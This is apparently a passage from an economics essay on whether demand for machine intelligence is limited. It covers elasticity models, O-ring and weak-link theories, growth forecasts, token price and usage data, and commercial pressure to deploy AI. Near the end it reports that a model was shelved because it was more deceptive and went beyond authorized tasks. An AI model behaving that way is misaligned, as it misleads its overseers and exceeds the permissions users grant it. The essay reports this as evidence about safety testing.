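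With the higher elasticity, the same tenfold increase cuts the price by only a third, and spending rises more than sixfold. The price also never drops below half its starting level, because intelligence ends up producing nearly all of the economy's output, so demand for it grows with its supply. Even the claim of lasting value holds in this case, though it was almost impossible with a fixed demand curve. The dispute over unlimited demand is therefore largely about whether σ is above or below one.

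### What the calibration can and cannot show

Kording and Marinescu set σ at 0.6 and acknowledge that nobody has measured it directly. They borrow the figure from estimates of how easily American manufacturers substitute capital for labour, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligent one. The analogy is loose because manufacturing labour includes physical work such as lifting and welding, and manufacturing capital includes computers.

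They also give the physical sector a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, a value they chose to illustrate a particular pattern in wages. The ceiling is very sensitive to this weight. If the economy starts with equal amounts of P and I, their values imply that ten times as much intelligence multiplies output by 4.4, and unlimited intelligence multiplies it by about 11. If the physical weight is 0.3, close to the share of American workers whose jobs require them to use their feet or legs, the ceiling drops to about six times the starting output. Since an elevenfold increase in output would still be a large gain, the height of the ceiling matters more than whether there is one.

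The ceiling also limits output only relative to physical output, P. Once intelligence is abundant, total output grows as fast as the physical sector does. Kording and Marinescu note that American capital input grew by 3.4 per cent a year between 1987 and 2024, so a saturated economy can still grow. Displaced workers can also add to physical output, which rises by about 70 per cent under the paper's baseline values if everyone moves into the physical sector and the stock of equipment stays the same.

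### Wages as intelligence becomes cheap

In the model, AI takes over a growing share of intelligence tasks, and the people who did them move into physical work. Cheap intelligence raises output, which makes physical workers more valuable and pushes wages up, but having more workers compete for the same tools and buildings pushes wages down. Under the baseline assumptions, wages rise only if output grows by a larger percentage than the share of workers in physical jobs. If that share doubles from 30 to 60 per cent, output has to more than double for wages to rise.

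In Kording and Marinescu's model, wages first rise and then fall as automation proceeds with a fixed amount of AI. This suggests that early gains may not last, but it is not a forecast, because they chose some of the weights to produce that shape. When they raise the physical sector's weight from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise throughout. Doubling the stock of physical capital makes the rise steeper and the peak higher.

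If the amount of AI doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off once AI has taken over every intelligence task. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly but still do not fall. Wages do fall if the elasticity is 1.33, because AI products can then replace in-person services and physical goods. After full automation, wages start to rise again, without limit. The conditions that would keep demand for machine cognition strongest are therefore the worst for workers during the transition.

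### When one weak step spoils the product

The two-sector model adds up quantities, but for many products quality matters more. In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, although almost every other part worked. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In this theory, the failure of any step ruins the whole product, so making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others, as *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) explains in the words of the economist David Autor. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works.

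Suppose a product needs ten steps to succeed, and each independently succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The product then succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. If a worker raises the success rate of one step to 99 per cent, the product's success rate rises by about 3.5 percentage points. If AI already does the other nine steps perfectly, the same improvement adds 9 points. Better AI therefore makes improving the human step more than twice as valuable, while spending more on the nine perfect steps would not raise the success rate.

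By the same arithmetic, buyers have a reason to pay for better AI until it is nearly perfect. A system that does each of the ten steps with 99 per cent reliability delivers a sound product about 90 per cent of the time, and raising reliability to 99.9 per cent increases that to 99 per cent. A thousand extra copies of the less reliable system would not close that gap unless somebody could easily tell which of their products were sound.

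Gans and Goldfarb (2026) add in *O-Ring Automation* that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the rest. Suppose a worker has six hours for three tasks, and each hour spent on a task adds 30 percentage points to its quality, up to 100 per cent. The quality of the finished product is the three task qualities multiplied together. With two hours on each task, the worker does all three at 60 per cent, and the product's quality is about 22 per cent. If a machine takes over one task and does it at only 50 per cent, the worker can spend three hours on each of the other two and do both at 90 per cent, which raises the product's quality to about 41 per cent.

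Handing the same machine a second task would lower quality to 25 per cent, so the firm stops at one. It should hand over the second only when the machine's quality passes 81 per cent. AI can therefore improve steadily for years without changing a job and then change it suddenly. Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise while automation is partial. They conclude that the common AI exposure indices, which add up the tasks AI could do in each job, overstate how many people it will displace.

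The order of the tasks also matters. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026), firms gain most when the steps AI can do are next to one another. Suppose a report has six 30-minute steps, AI can do three of them instantly, and a person needs 20 minutes to check the work each time AI hands it over. If the three AI steps are consecutive, the firm makes one check and saves 70 minutes. If they alternate with human steps, it makes three checks and saves only 30 minutes.

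A firm may even give AI a step that people do better, because this joins two automated stretches of work into one, which needs fewer checks. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the neighbouring ones, which is consistent with this. Firms can therefore rearrange work to reduce the checking that limits demand for machine cognition.

### Weak links and economic growth

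Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applies the same reasoning to whole economies. In an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he observes that office workers have roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. In his terms, the tasks that computers don't do are the weak links.

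Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model an economy in which either people or machines can do each task, and in which all tasks are essential. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of income, and nothing else changes, output rises to

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

times its old level, where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With s and σ both at 0.5, this gives the doubling in the two-sector example.

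| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of income (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| A third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They suggest that cognitive work earns about a third of income, in which case infinitely productive AI would raise output by less than a fifth. But the gains depend as much on the share of tasks AI performs as on the elasticity. Even at 0.3, raising that share from a third to 95 per cent would triple output.

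Their best evidence for a low elasticity is the share of business output that computers earn for their owners. It rose to about 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. The dollar total still rose because the economy grew, but a declining share is what we should expect if extra computing power adds less and less to a fixed set of tasks. Computers have also taken over new tasks, which should have raised their share, so the underlying decline was probably steeper. However, most of that period came before AI systems could write a report or a program, so computers may have become better substitutes for people than the series shows.

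Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if Americans had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, but the machines had kept improving at their actual rate, at least 87 per cent of later productivity growth would not have happened. Better machines mattered mostly because people kept finding new uses for them. This suggests that much more intelligence will achieve little if it is applied to the same tasks, but may achieve a great deal if it can take on new ones.

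The weak point of this estimate is its measure of automation, which came from asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing each year. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the gap between how fast machines and people improved in the whole business sector falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The forecasts vary widely with how fast machines improve. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would have been on the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. The model is no longer realistic when income becomes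 infinite, but the simulation does show that weak links delay very fast growth and do not necessarily prevent it.

The forecasts have also changed between drafts. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an earlier version in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. By July, the fastest scenario had growth of 13 per cent in 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor, who expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does, forecasts growth of at least 30 per cent.

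Weak links may not reduce the dangers of AI. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damaging a single link can do a lot of harm when every link is essential. A criminal needs to break only one part of the financial system, while a bank that wants to work faster has to improve most of its parts.

### Bottlenecks in research

AI could loosen all these limits if it sped up science, since new ideas can improve ovens as well as pastry orders. But research also consists of many tasks. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which researchers cannot skip any of these tasks. If machines do half the tasks instantly and the people who did them move to the other half, invention takes half as long. Faster machines cannot shorten it any further,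 because people still do the other tasks.

The model also explains why a century of automation did not speed up growth. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of research tasks each year, which frees 1 per cent of researchers to work on the rest. If every task also takes 1 per cent more work each year because the easy discoveries are gone, the two effects cancel out.

Researchers disagree about whether discoveries are getting harder. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, describes two rival studies. Nick Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes 18 times as much research effort as it did in 1971, with similar patterns in other industries. Teresa Fort and colleagues studied four decades of records from American firms and found that a dollar of research produces at least as many new ideas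 as it used to, and that new ideas help a firm grow about as much as before. They attribute slow growth to trends that affect all firms alike.

If Bloom and colleagues are right, the economy needs ever more researchers to maintain its growth, so demand for intelligence in research should last even though each researcher achieves less. EIG takes the findings of Fort and colleagues to mean that millions of artificial geniuses might not bring a boom, because something else is holding firms back. This does not quite follow, because if an idea still adds as much to a firm's growth as it did in 1980, more ideas should still add growth, whatever else is slowing firms down. EIG's inference is safer if firms grow mainly by taking customers from one another. Fort and colleagues also use patents to measure ideas, which is a problem because firms can file more patents for smaller inventions.

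Kording and Marinescu also see reason for caution in the record of computers, which added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. The productivity of medical research kept falling as laboratories acquired more of them. However, a computer does only the parts of research that someone has programmed it to do, and an AI that could choose hypotheses and plan experiments would remove many more bottlenecks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several ways around the obstacles to AI research, such as generating data in simulations when real data run short, and leaves open how much each obstacle matters.

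### An economy in which AI can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens if no bottleneck in the economy requires human labour. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of human work with a finite amount of computing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, which need not.

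His main result is that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. Suppose people kept one such task to themselves while computing power grew without limit. The other tasks would become abundant, and each extra unit of computing would add less and less to them, until it was worth using computers for the human task too. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace every human worker, and A is a constant. Each extra unit of computing then adds A to output, however many the economy already has. This is the clearest theoretical case for the lasting value of machine intelligence, and it holds for almost any way of combining tasks, because computers can now do whichever task is scarcest.

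People would still earn wages in such an economy, equal to the cost of the computing their work saves. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, but labour's share of income would approach zero. He estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain between 10^16 and 10^18. On these figures, those computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, and their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains.

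Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches this result by removing the physical limit: he assumes that computers can control whatever machines physical work requires, and he treats Q as a bundle of computing and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to his chapter, object that materials such as rare earth minerals could still hold back growth, because work cannot readily produce more of them. They also doubt that computing will grow so smoothly. Chip improvements have slowed, and one analysis of visual tasks that AI could already do found that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

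Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, estimates how long the limit set by physical work might last. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking and picking things up, are often the hardest for machines. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing grows by about 22 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after 92. In between, workers keep about half of all income.

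His numbers are rough, and he chose the widest gap consistent with his sources. A gap of only a hundredfold is also consistent with them, and machines could then take over physical work after about 35 years. He assumes an elasticity of exactly one, at which a fixed amount of physical work slows growth without stopping it. During the decades when people did all the physical work, output would still grow at about half the rate of computing, or roughly 10 per cent a year.

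Others doubt that full automation would benefit workers or remove every bottleneck. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), explosive growth comes with stagnant long-run wages. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues, contrary to Restrepo, that human checkers would remain scarce even after AI can do every task. Firms that deploy AI faster than people can check it would produce work that looks valuable but isn't, so measured output could rise without real output rising.

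### The case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu are among the researchers who expect AI to cause explosive growth. In his 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu defined this as growth of at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20 per cent a year, for a decade or more. He thought it was about 65 per cent likely if AI could do most or all human tasks, while Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent.

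Besiroglu starts from the fact that ideas, like trained models, are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use them at once. If an economy doubles its workers and its machines, it can double its output by copying everything it already does. It also has twice as many people looking for ideas, so output more than doubles. For much of history, a richer economy supported more people, whose ideas made it richer still. He thinks this loop stalled in the twentieth century because people reproduce slowly however rich they become. AI workers would restart it, since a richer economy could build more of them within months.

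Clancy replied that every task has to be done before growth can speed up, and Besiroglu answered that even large bottlenecks leave plenty of room. He estimated that AI could multiply output by ten to a hundred even if it could never do a quarter of all tasks. Part of the gain comes from moving workers, which the static calculation by Jones and Tonetti leaves out. If everyone moves to the remaining quarter, each of those tasks has four times as many people. In an economy where people initially do all the tasks and can switch freely, the ceiling on output becomes

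4^(1 / (1 − σ))

times the old level, which is about 7 at an elasticity of 0.3, 16 at 0.5 and 100 at 0.7.

Besiroglu's range therefore requires an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.7, which includes many of the estimates that sceptics cite. He and Jones could agree about the elasticity and still disagree about growth, because the growth rate depends heavily on how long the increase in output takes. A sixteenfold increase over 20 years is growth of about 15 per cent a year, but over a century it is less than 3 per cent.

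The calculation favours Besiroglu by assuming that a displaced accountant can become an electrician and will have the necessary tools. But it counts only tasks that AI can already do, and he expects investors to concentrate on the rest. As knowledge work becomes cheap, the relative price of manufacturing and construction should rise, making them more profitable to automate. Difficult bottlenecks might even make growth more abrupt, because removing the last one would release all the productivity it had held back.

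Clancy's best reply is that American growth has stayed near 2 per cent a year, even though rising wages have made it profitable to automate scarce labour for more than a century and firms have spent more and more on research. Besiroglu thinks AI is different because earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and engineers had to redesign factories around them. One AI model can learn many tasks at once, and developers can make it better partly by buying more computing. These differences are a good reason to expect faster automation of cognitive work, but it is less clear that they apply to plumbing, which has to be done in people's homes.

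### Getting round the physical limit

The ceiling in the two-sector model disappears if enough physical work becomes remote or if machines can do it. A plumber might guide a customer through a simple repair by video, and a doctor might examine a patient through a cheap home sensor. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones, which would raise the elasticity and might leave AI's contribution to output without a limit.

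The boundary between cognitive and physical work is uncertain. By one estimate, 60 per cent of American workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, so 40 per cent could not, but only 30 per cent have jobs that need their feet or legs. The pandemic also showed that remote work can be a poor substitute for in-person work, as school districts that taught online had significantly worse results than those that kept classrooms open. A good AI tutor might do better than a hurried video lesson, but schools also provide an adult who makes children sit down and try.

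Governments might also resist the change. Kording and Marinescu suggest that taxing virtual substitutes for in-person services could protect wages during automation. The tax would do this by keeping the elasticity low, which would also reduce demand for machine cognition.

Robots would get around the limit more directly, because they would increase P itself. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in intelligence reduced spending on it from 0.5 to 0.17. If robots then multiplied physical output by ten as well, total output would rise to ten, the price of intelligence would return to its starting level, and spending on it would rise to five. Cheap robots could therefore increase demand for machine cognition more than cheaper machine cognition could.

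Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve slowly. By their figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years. The price of a given AI task was halving about every six months. But their robot prices come from a 2021 forecast, which predates most attempts to control robots with large AI models. Many factories had no use for a robot at any price because somebody had to program each movement, so hardware prices are a poor guide to how quickly robots will spread once software removes that obstacle.

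Robots would still take longer to multiply than software, because a factory has to build each one and customers need space and power to run it. If robots could build most of the next generation of robots, physical output might grow much faster than 3.4 per cent a year, but energy, materials and construction time would then limit growth.

### How to measure the elasticity

Existing estimates of the elasticity of substitution mostly concern capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that favours 0.3 and two recent papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They regard these figures as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks, because the estimates include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. All of them are below one, which modestly supports saturation, but none compares cognitive with physical work.

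A direct test would follow spending as cognitive work becomes cheaper. In the two-sector model, the ratio of spending on intelligence to spending on physical work changes in proportion to

(price of intelligence / price of physical work)^(1 − σ)

If the price of cognitive work halves relative to other inputs, the ratio of spending on cognitive work to spending on those inputs falls by about 30 per cent when the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, stays the same when σ is 1, and doubles when σ is 2. Economists could estimate σ by comparing industries in which AI lowers the cost of cognitive work by different amounts. They would need the price of finished work, including checking, rather than the price of tokens. They would also have to count the wages of people who do cognitive work, since spending on AI can rise simply because AI replaces them.

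Estimating the height of the ceiling requires other measurements. One is the share of income that goes to physical tasks, which Kording and Marinescu had to assume. Another is the share of workers in physical jobs, because in their baseline model automation can lower wages only if that share is rising. To estimate the speed of automation, researchers need to know the cost of an hour of useful robot work. They also need a record of which tasks machines take over each year that is more reliable than a chatbot's account of the 1950s.

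Even a careful estimate of the elasticity would apply only to a particular length of time. In its first year with cheap analysis, a hospital has the same wards and nurses, so the elasticity may be close to zero. Over ten years it can treat more patients at home, move consultations online and buy machines that do some of the lifting. An elasticity measured over a year or two would therefore probably be too low for a forecast of the 2040s. To estimate the long-run figure, researchers will have to follow the same firms long enough to see them make such changes.

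## What spending on AI shows about demand and the pressure to deploy

Companies have sold access to language models for long enough to show how buyers respond as prices fall, though nobody has yet followed firms through ten years of cheap analysis. These sales are more direct evidence of demand for AI than graduate employment data, but they are hard to interpret because the product has changed almost as fast as its price.

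### How fast prices have fallen

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop.

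Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study, the cost of passing fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a second.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly records from the OpenRouter marketplace for February 2024 to October 2026. The price per token for models of the same ability, speed and other features fell by 71 per cent a year. The average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17 per cent a year, so they took most of the gain as better models.

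Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Prices fall mainly because new models offer more ability for the same money, and some of the best models have recently become more expensive. Tunguz notes that Anthropic priced its Fable 5 model at $50 per million tokens of output, twice the price of its Opus 5. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that Google would double the prices of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December 2026. He listed two small models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, at 50 cents per million tokens of output, a hundredth of the price of Fable 5.

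### Volumes and revenue

OpenRouter's customers used 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion a week in October 2026, nearly 14,000 times as many. A small marketplace can grow by taking customers from elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenRouter's volume grew no faster than the volume Google reports across its own products.

Revenue has also grown faster than most forecasters expected. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. AI experts came closer but were still too cautious. Company leaders, who have an interest in high forecasts,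 were slightly too optimistic, but by his scoring their forecasts were more accurate than the outsiders'.

American firms told the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta (2026) that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, or roughly $280 billion in total. In an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that buyers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The two totals probably cover different things, since a firm's AI budget can include staff and equipment as well as models. Even $2,068 per employee would pay for only about 69 hours of a $30-an-hour graduate's time, so spending at this level can't show how demand would change if AI became a large part of firms' costs.

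OpenAI's revenue growth has recently stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its own target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Annualised revenue extrapolates sales from a recent period, such as a month, to a full year, and OpenAI would not say how it calculates the figure. Its revenue had grown by 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

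OpenAI's stall is weak evidence of a ceiling on total demand, because its rivals were gaining customers. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, 1.7 times OpenAI's. That is an annual rate of about $68 billion, which brings the two companies' combined rate to about $118 billion.

### Why revenue growth does not give the elasticity

Revenue growth has the same weakness as the doubling in spending that Slok cites, because it mixes the response to lower prices with the effects of better models and new customers. Suppose ten law firms each buy 100 contract reviews a month from an AI company at $1 each. A year later, the price has fallen to 50 cents and each firm buys 120 reviews. The model can now draft clauses too, so each firm also buys 100 drafts at 50 cents each, and ten new firms buy the same amounts.

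The AI company's revenue has risen from $1,000 to $2,200 a month. It sells 4.4 times as many pieces of work at half the price, which looks like an elasticity of about 2.1. But the original firms bought only a fifth more reviews, which implies an elasticity of about 0.26. The true figure is somewhere between the two, since some of the new firms may have joined for the lower price and others because the product could do more.

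Comparing growth in tokens with the fall in price can give a very misleading estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. In the OpenRouter figures, the elasticity appears to be about 2.9 if we use the price of a given ability, and about 19 if we use the average price that buyers paid. Neither estimate is reliable, because most of the growth came from better models and new customers.

The investment firm Wing argues in *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* that a tenfold price cut has led to a more than tenfold increase in demand, though it concedes that its figures indicate a direction and don't measure elasticity. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that some new models mainly attracted new users while others mainly took users from existing models, so growth in one model's sales may add little to the market as a whole.

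Spending on AI has clearly risen so far, whatever the reason, but the reason matters for forecasts. If better models cause most of the growth, spending could level off when progress slows, even if prices keep falling.

### Estimates of the elasticity

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* estimates a short-run price elasticity of 1.11 by comparing the sales of companies that host the same open model, one that anyone may download and run, at different prices on the same day. This holds the quality of the model constant. But a customer who switches hosts adds nothing to total demand, so the elasticity for the whole market should be well below 1.11. A tenfold price cut would then reduce total spending in the short run. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response doesn't come from buyers' decisions.

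In an undergraduate thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) estimated an elasticity of 0.78. The price of a given model hardly ever changes, so Lisk grouped models by company and price tier. The estimate depends on an assumption about how much AI people buy outside OpenRouter, and assuming a smaller market raises it to 1.10.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about 0.7 by comparing models of similar ability that sold at different prices. When they followed sales after individual models changed price, they got 0.87, with a plausible range from 0.36 to 1.49. They suspect that the first figure is too low, because a seller facing such weak price sensitivity could raise its price, sell fewer tokens and earn more. AI companies' profit margins imply an elasticity of 1.4 to 1.9 for each model. But the companies may be keeping prices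 low to win customers, in which case the margins are a poor guide to elasticity.

| Source | What it compares | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* | Hosts selling the same open model | 1.11 |
| Lisk | Groups of models from one company | 0.78 to 1.10 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar models at different prices | 0.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same model after a price change | 0.87 |

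*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites similar estimates for cloud computing, a neighbouring market, ranging from 0.5 to 1.2. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall but varying widely between buyers. Businesses pay high prices for models they rely on, while hobbyists switch to whatever is cheap.

The best evidence for a stronger response comes from a temporary discount on two OpenAI models, Terra and Luna. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold. Spending on Luna would have risen unless the discount exceeded 93 per cent. Use of other companies' models rose slightly over the same period, so most of the extra use does not seem to have come from customers switching away from them. Use stayed high after the discounts ended, although OpenRouter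 attributes this mostly to a few very large customers. Some buyers may have moved work to OpenRouter from elsewhere, which would make the response look larger than it was.

All these estimates cover weeks or months, and firms need longer than that to reorganise their work around cheaper AI. The elasticity over several years could therefore be above one, as Altman assumes, but nobody has measured it.

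Buyers respond more reliably to ability than to price. On Zhang and colleagues' scale, the best available models improve by about one standard deviation a year, and a model with that much more ability gets about 15 times the share of use. Its seller would have to cut the price between fourfold and fiftyfold to gain as much through price alone, depending on which estimate of price elasticity is right.

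This pattern fits the distinction between more thinking and better thinking. Customers use a model until one more query is worth only what it costs, so as the price of a given level of ability falls, the last query is worth less every year. That is direct evidence against the lasting value of ordinary machine intelligence. It does not apply to the newest and most capable models, whose prices companies can still raise.

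### Where the demand is

Programming accounts for about half of the OpenRouter tokens classified by use, and technology for another fifth. Finance, law and health together make up about 4 per cent. Token counts overstate the value of programming, because a coding system may read the same files many times. OpenRouter serves mostly software developers, while many banks and hospitals buy AI through contracts that its figures do not cover.

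Programmers also care more than other users about having the best model. Improving a model by one standard deviation multiplies its share by about 21 in programming, but by less than two in trivia. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* found that people used the most capable models, on average, for programming and the least capable for translation. Buyers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine marketing and only 16 cents for law. Even in the top tenth of use, ranked by model ability, buyers chose models well short of the best available, so most evidently did not think the best was worth its price.

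Demand is strong in software partly because the work is already on a computer and tests can catch many of the errors, and partly because programmers had usable products first. In *KI ist anders*, asator quotes a later version of the same paper, according to which the applications that turn models into usable products are still in their infancy outside a few industries. If so, demand in law or medicine may be weak only for now. But if lawyers buy little because they must check every document, better applications will have a limited effect.

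### Work inside the AI companies

AI companies use a great deal of machine cognition themselves, and none of it appears in their revenue. According to an Anthropic securities filing, which Infobae covered in October 2026 in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

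Neither figure measures value. Having 45 times as much code isn't 45 times as useful, and Anthropic's staff had already said they would otherwise have skipped some of the work they did with Claude. The research estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Still, a rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is large enough that the direction is hard to doubt.

Anthropic is an unusually favourable place for AI to do this work. Its staff know the system well, they can test most of what it produces, and the company pays the cost of computing rather than the price it charges customers. Anthropic can also use machine cognition to improve its next model, a use that a café or a law firm does not have. An AI company therefore has a reason to want more of it even if its customers have as much as they can use.

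### Deployment pressure

Deployment pressure is the commercial incentive to put AI systems to use sooner, more widely and with less human checking. It acts on both the companies that develop AI and the firms that buy it. If demand for machine cognition turned out to be limited, there would be less money to make, so at least the pressure to use AI more widely would probably weaken. For example, a café that already orders exactly the right amount of pastries has no reason to buy more analysis, and no competitor can force it to.

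The incentive to deploy sooner depends less on the size of the market than on what a company loses by waiting. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 per cent within a year, although the model has not changed. Newer models from rival companies take about four-fifths of the lost share. Companies that build products on these models also switch quickly. A new leading model typically becomes one of the ten most used in an application a week after it reaches OpenRouter, which leaves the application's developer little time to test it.

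They calculate from these estimates that a large developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 per cent of its market share in a year. If a company with 27 per cent of a $100 billion market released nothing for three months while its rivals carried on, its share would fall to about 16 per cent and it would lose $11 billion a year in sales. In a market half the size, the delay would cost half as much, but the company would still owe the same payments on its data centres. The estimates are for customers who can switch easily, so a developer with long contracts would lose less.

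Market growth also helps protect the revenue of companies that fall behind. The typical leading model that was still on sale a year after release had lost about 91 per cent of its share of use on OpenRouter but only 8 per cent of its revenue, because the total market had grown about twelvefold. If total spending had stayed the same, it would have lost more than 90 per cent of its revenue. A limit on total demand could therefore intensify competition for a time, since companies could grow only by taking customers from one another.

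Over several years the effect should reverse. If investors expect a smaller market, they will pay for fewer chips and training runs, models will improve more slowly, and a company that waits to deploy will fall behind less quickly. OpenAI shows some sign of this. It has cut the target for its latest fundraising round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is still short of it. But money already committed keeps the race going well after forecasts of demand have fallen. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that amount is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

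The race would continue even if the leading companies agreed to slow down. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if all of them stopped improving their models, each would still lose share to open models at about 41 per cent a year. Epoch AI found that the best models a person can run on a home computer trail the leading ones by a year or less.

Cheaper AI strengthens the incentive to check less, however large the market is. Once checking makes up nearly all the cost, as it did with the café's pastry order, the obvious way to save more is to check less. A law firm with few contracts to review faces the same choice as one with many, although it would save less in total.

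If demand is limited, the pressure to deploy AI will therefore probably be uneven. Few firms will hurry to buy better analysis where it no longer helps. But strong demand and rivalry can keep the pressure high in software and among AI developers, even if most of the economy has little use for more machine cognition.

### A release that OpenAI held back

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite the pressure to deploy. In September 2026 Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.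 In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The decision may have cost OpenAI revenue. Insiders blame the stall in its revenue largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2, but revenue had been flat since the end of September, and that model came out on 17 November. A successful October release might have filled some of the gap. OpenAI had expected annualised revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year.

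This is good evidence that safety tests can stop a release at a company with strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that they would do so whenever safety and profit conflict. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because business customers will not give file access to a model that goes beyond its permissions. It also made the decision while GPT-6 was selling well and quarterly revenue was up by half. A similar result in December, when revenue was flat and investors were hesitant, would have been a harder test.

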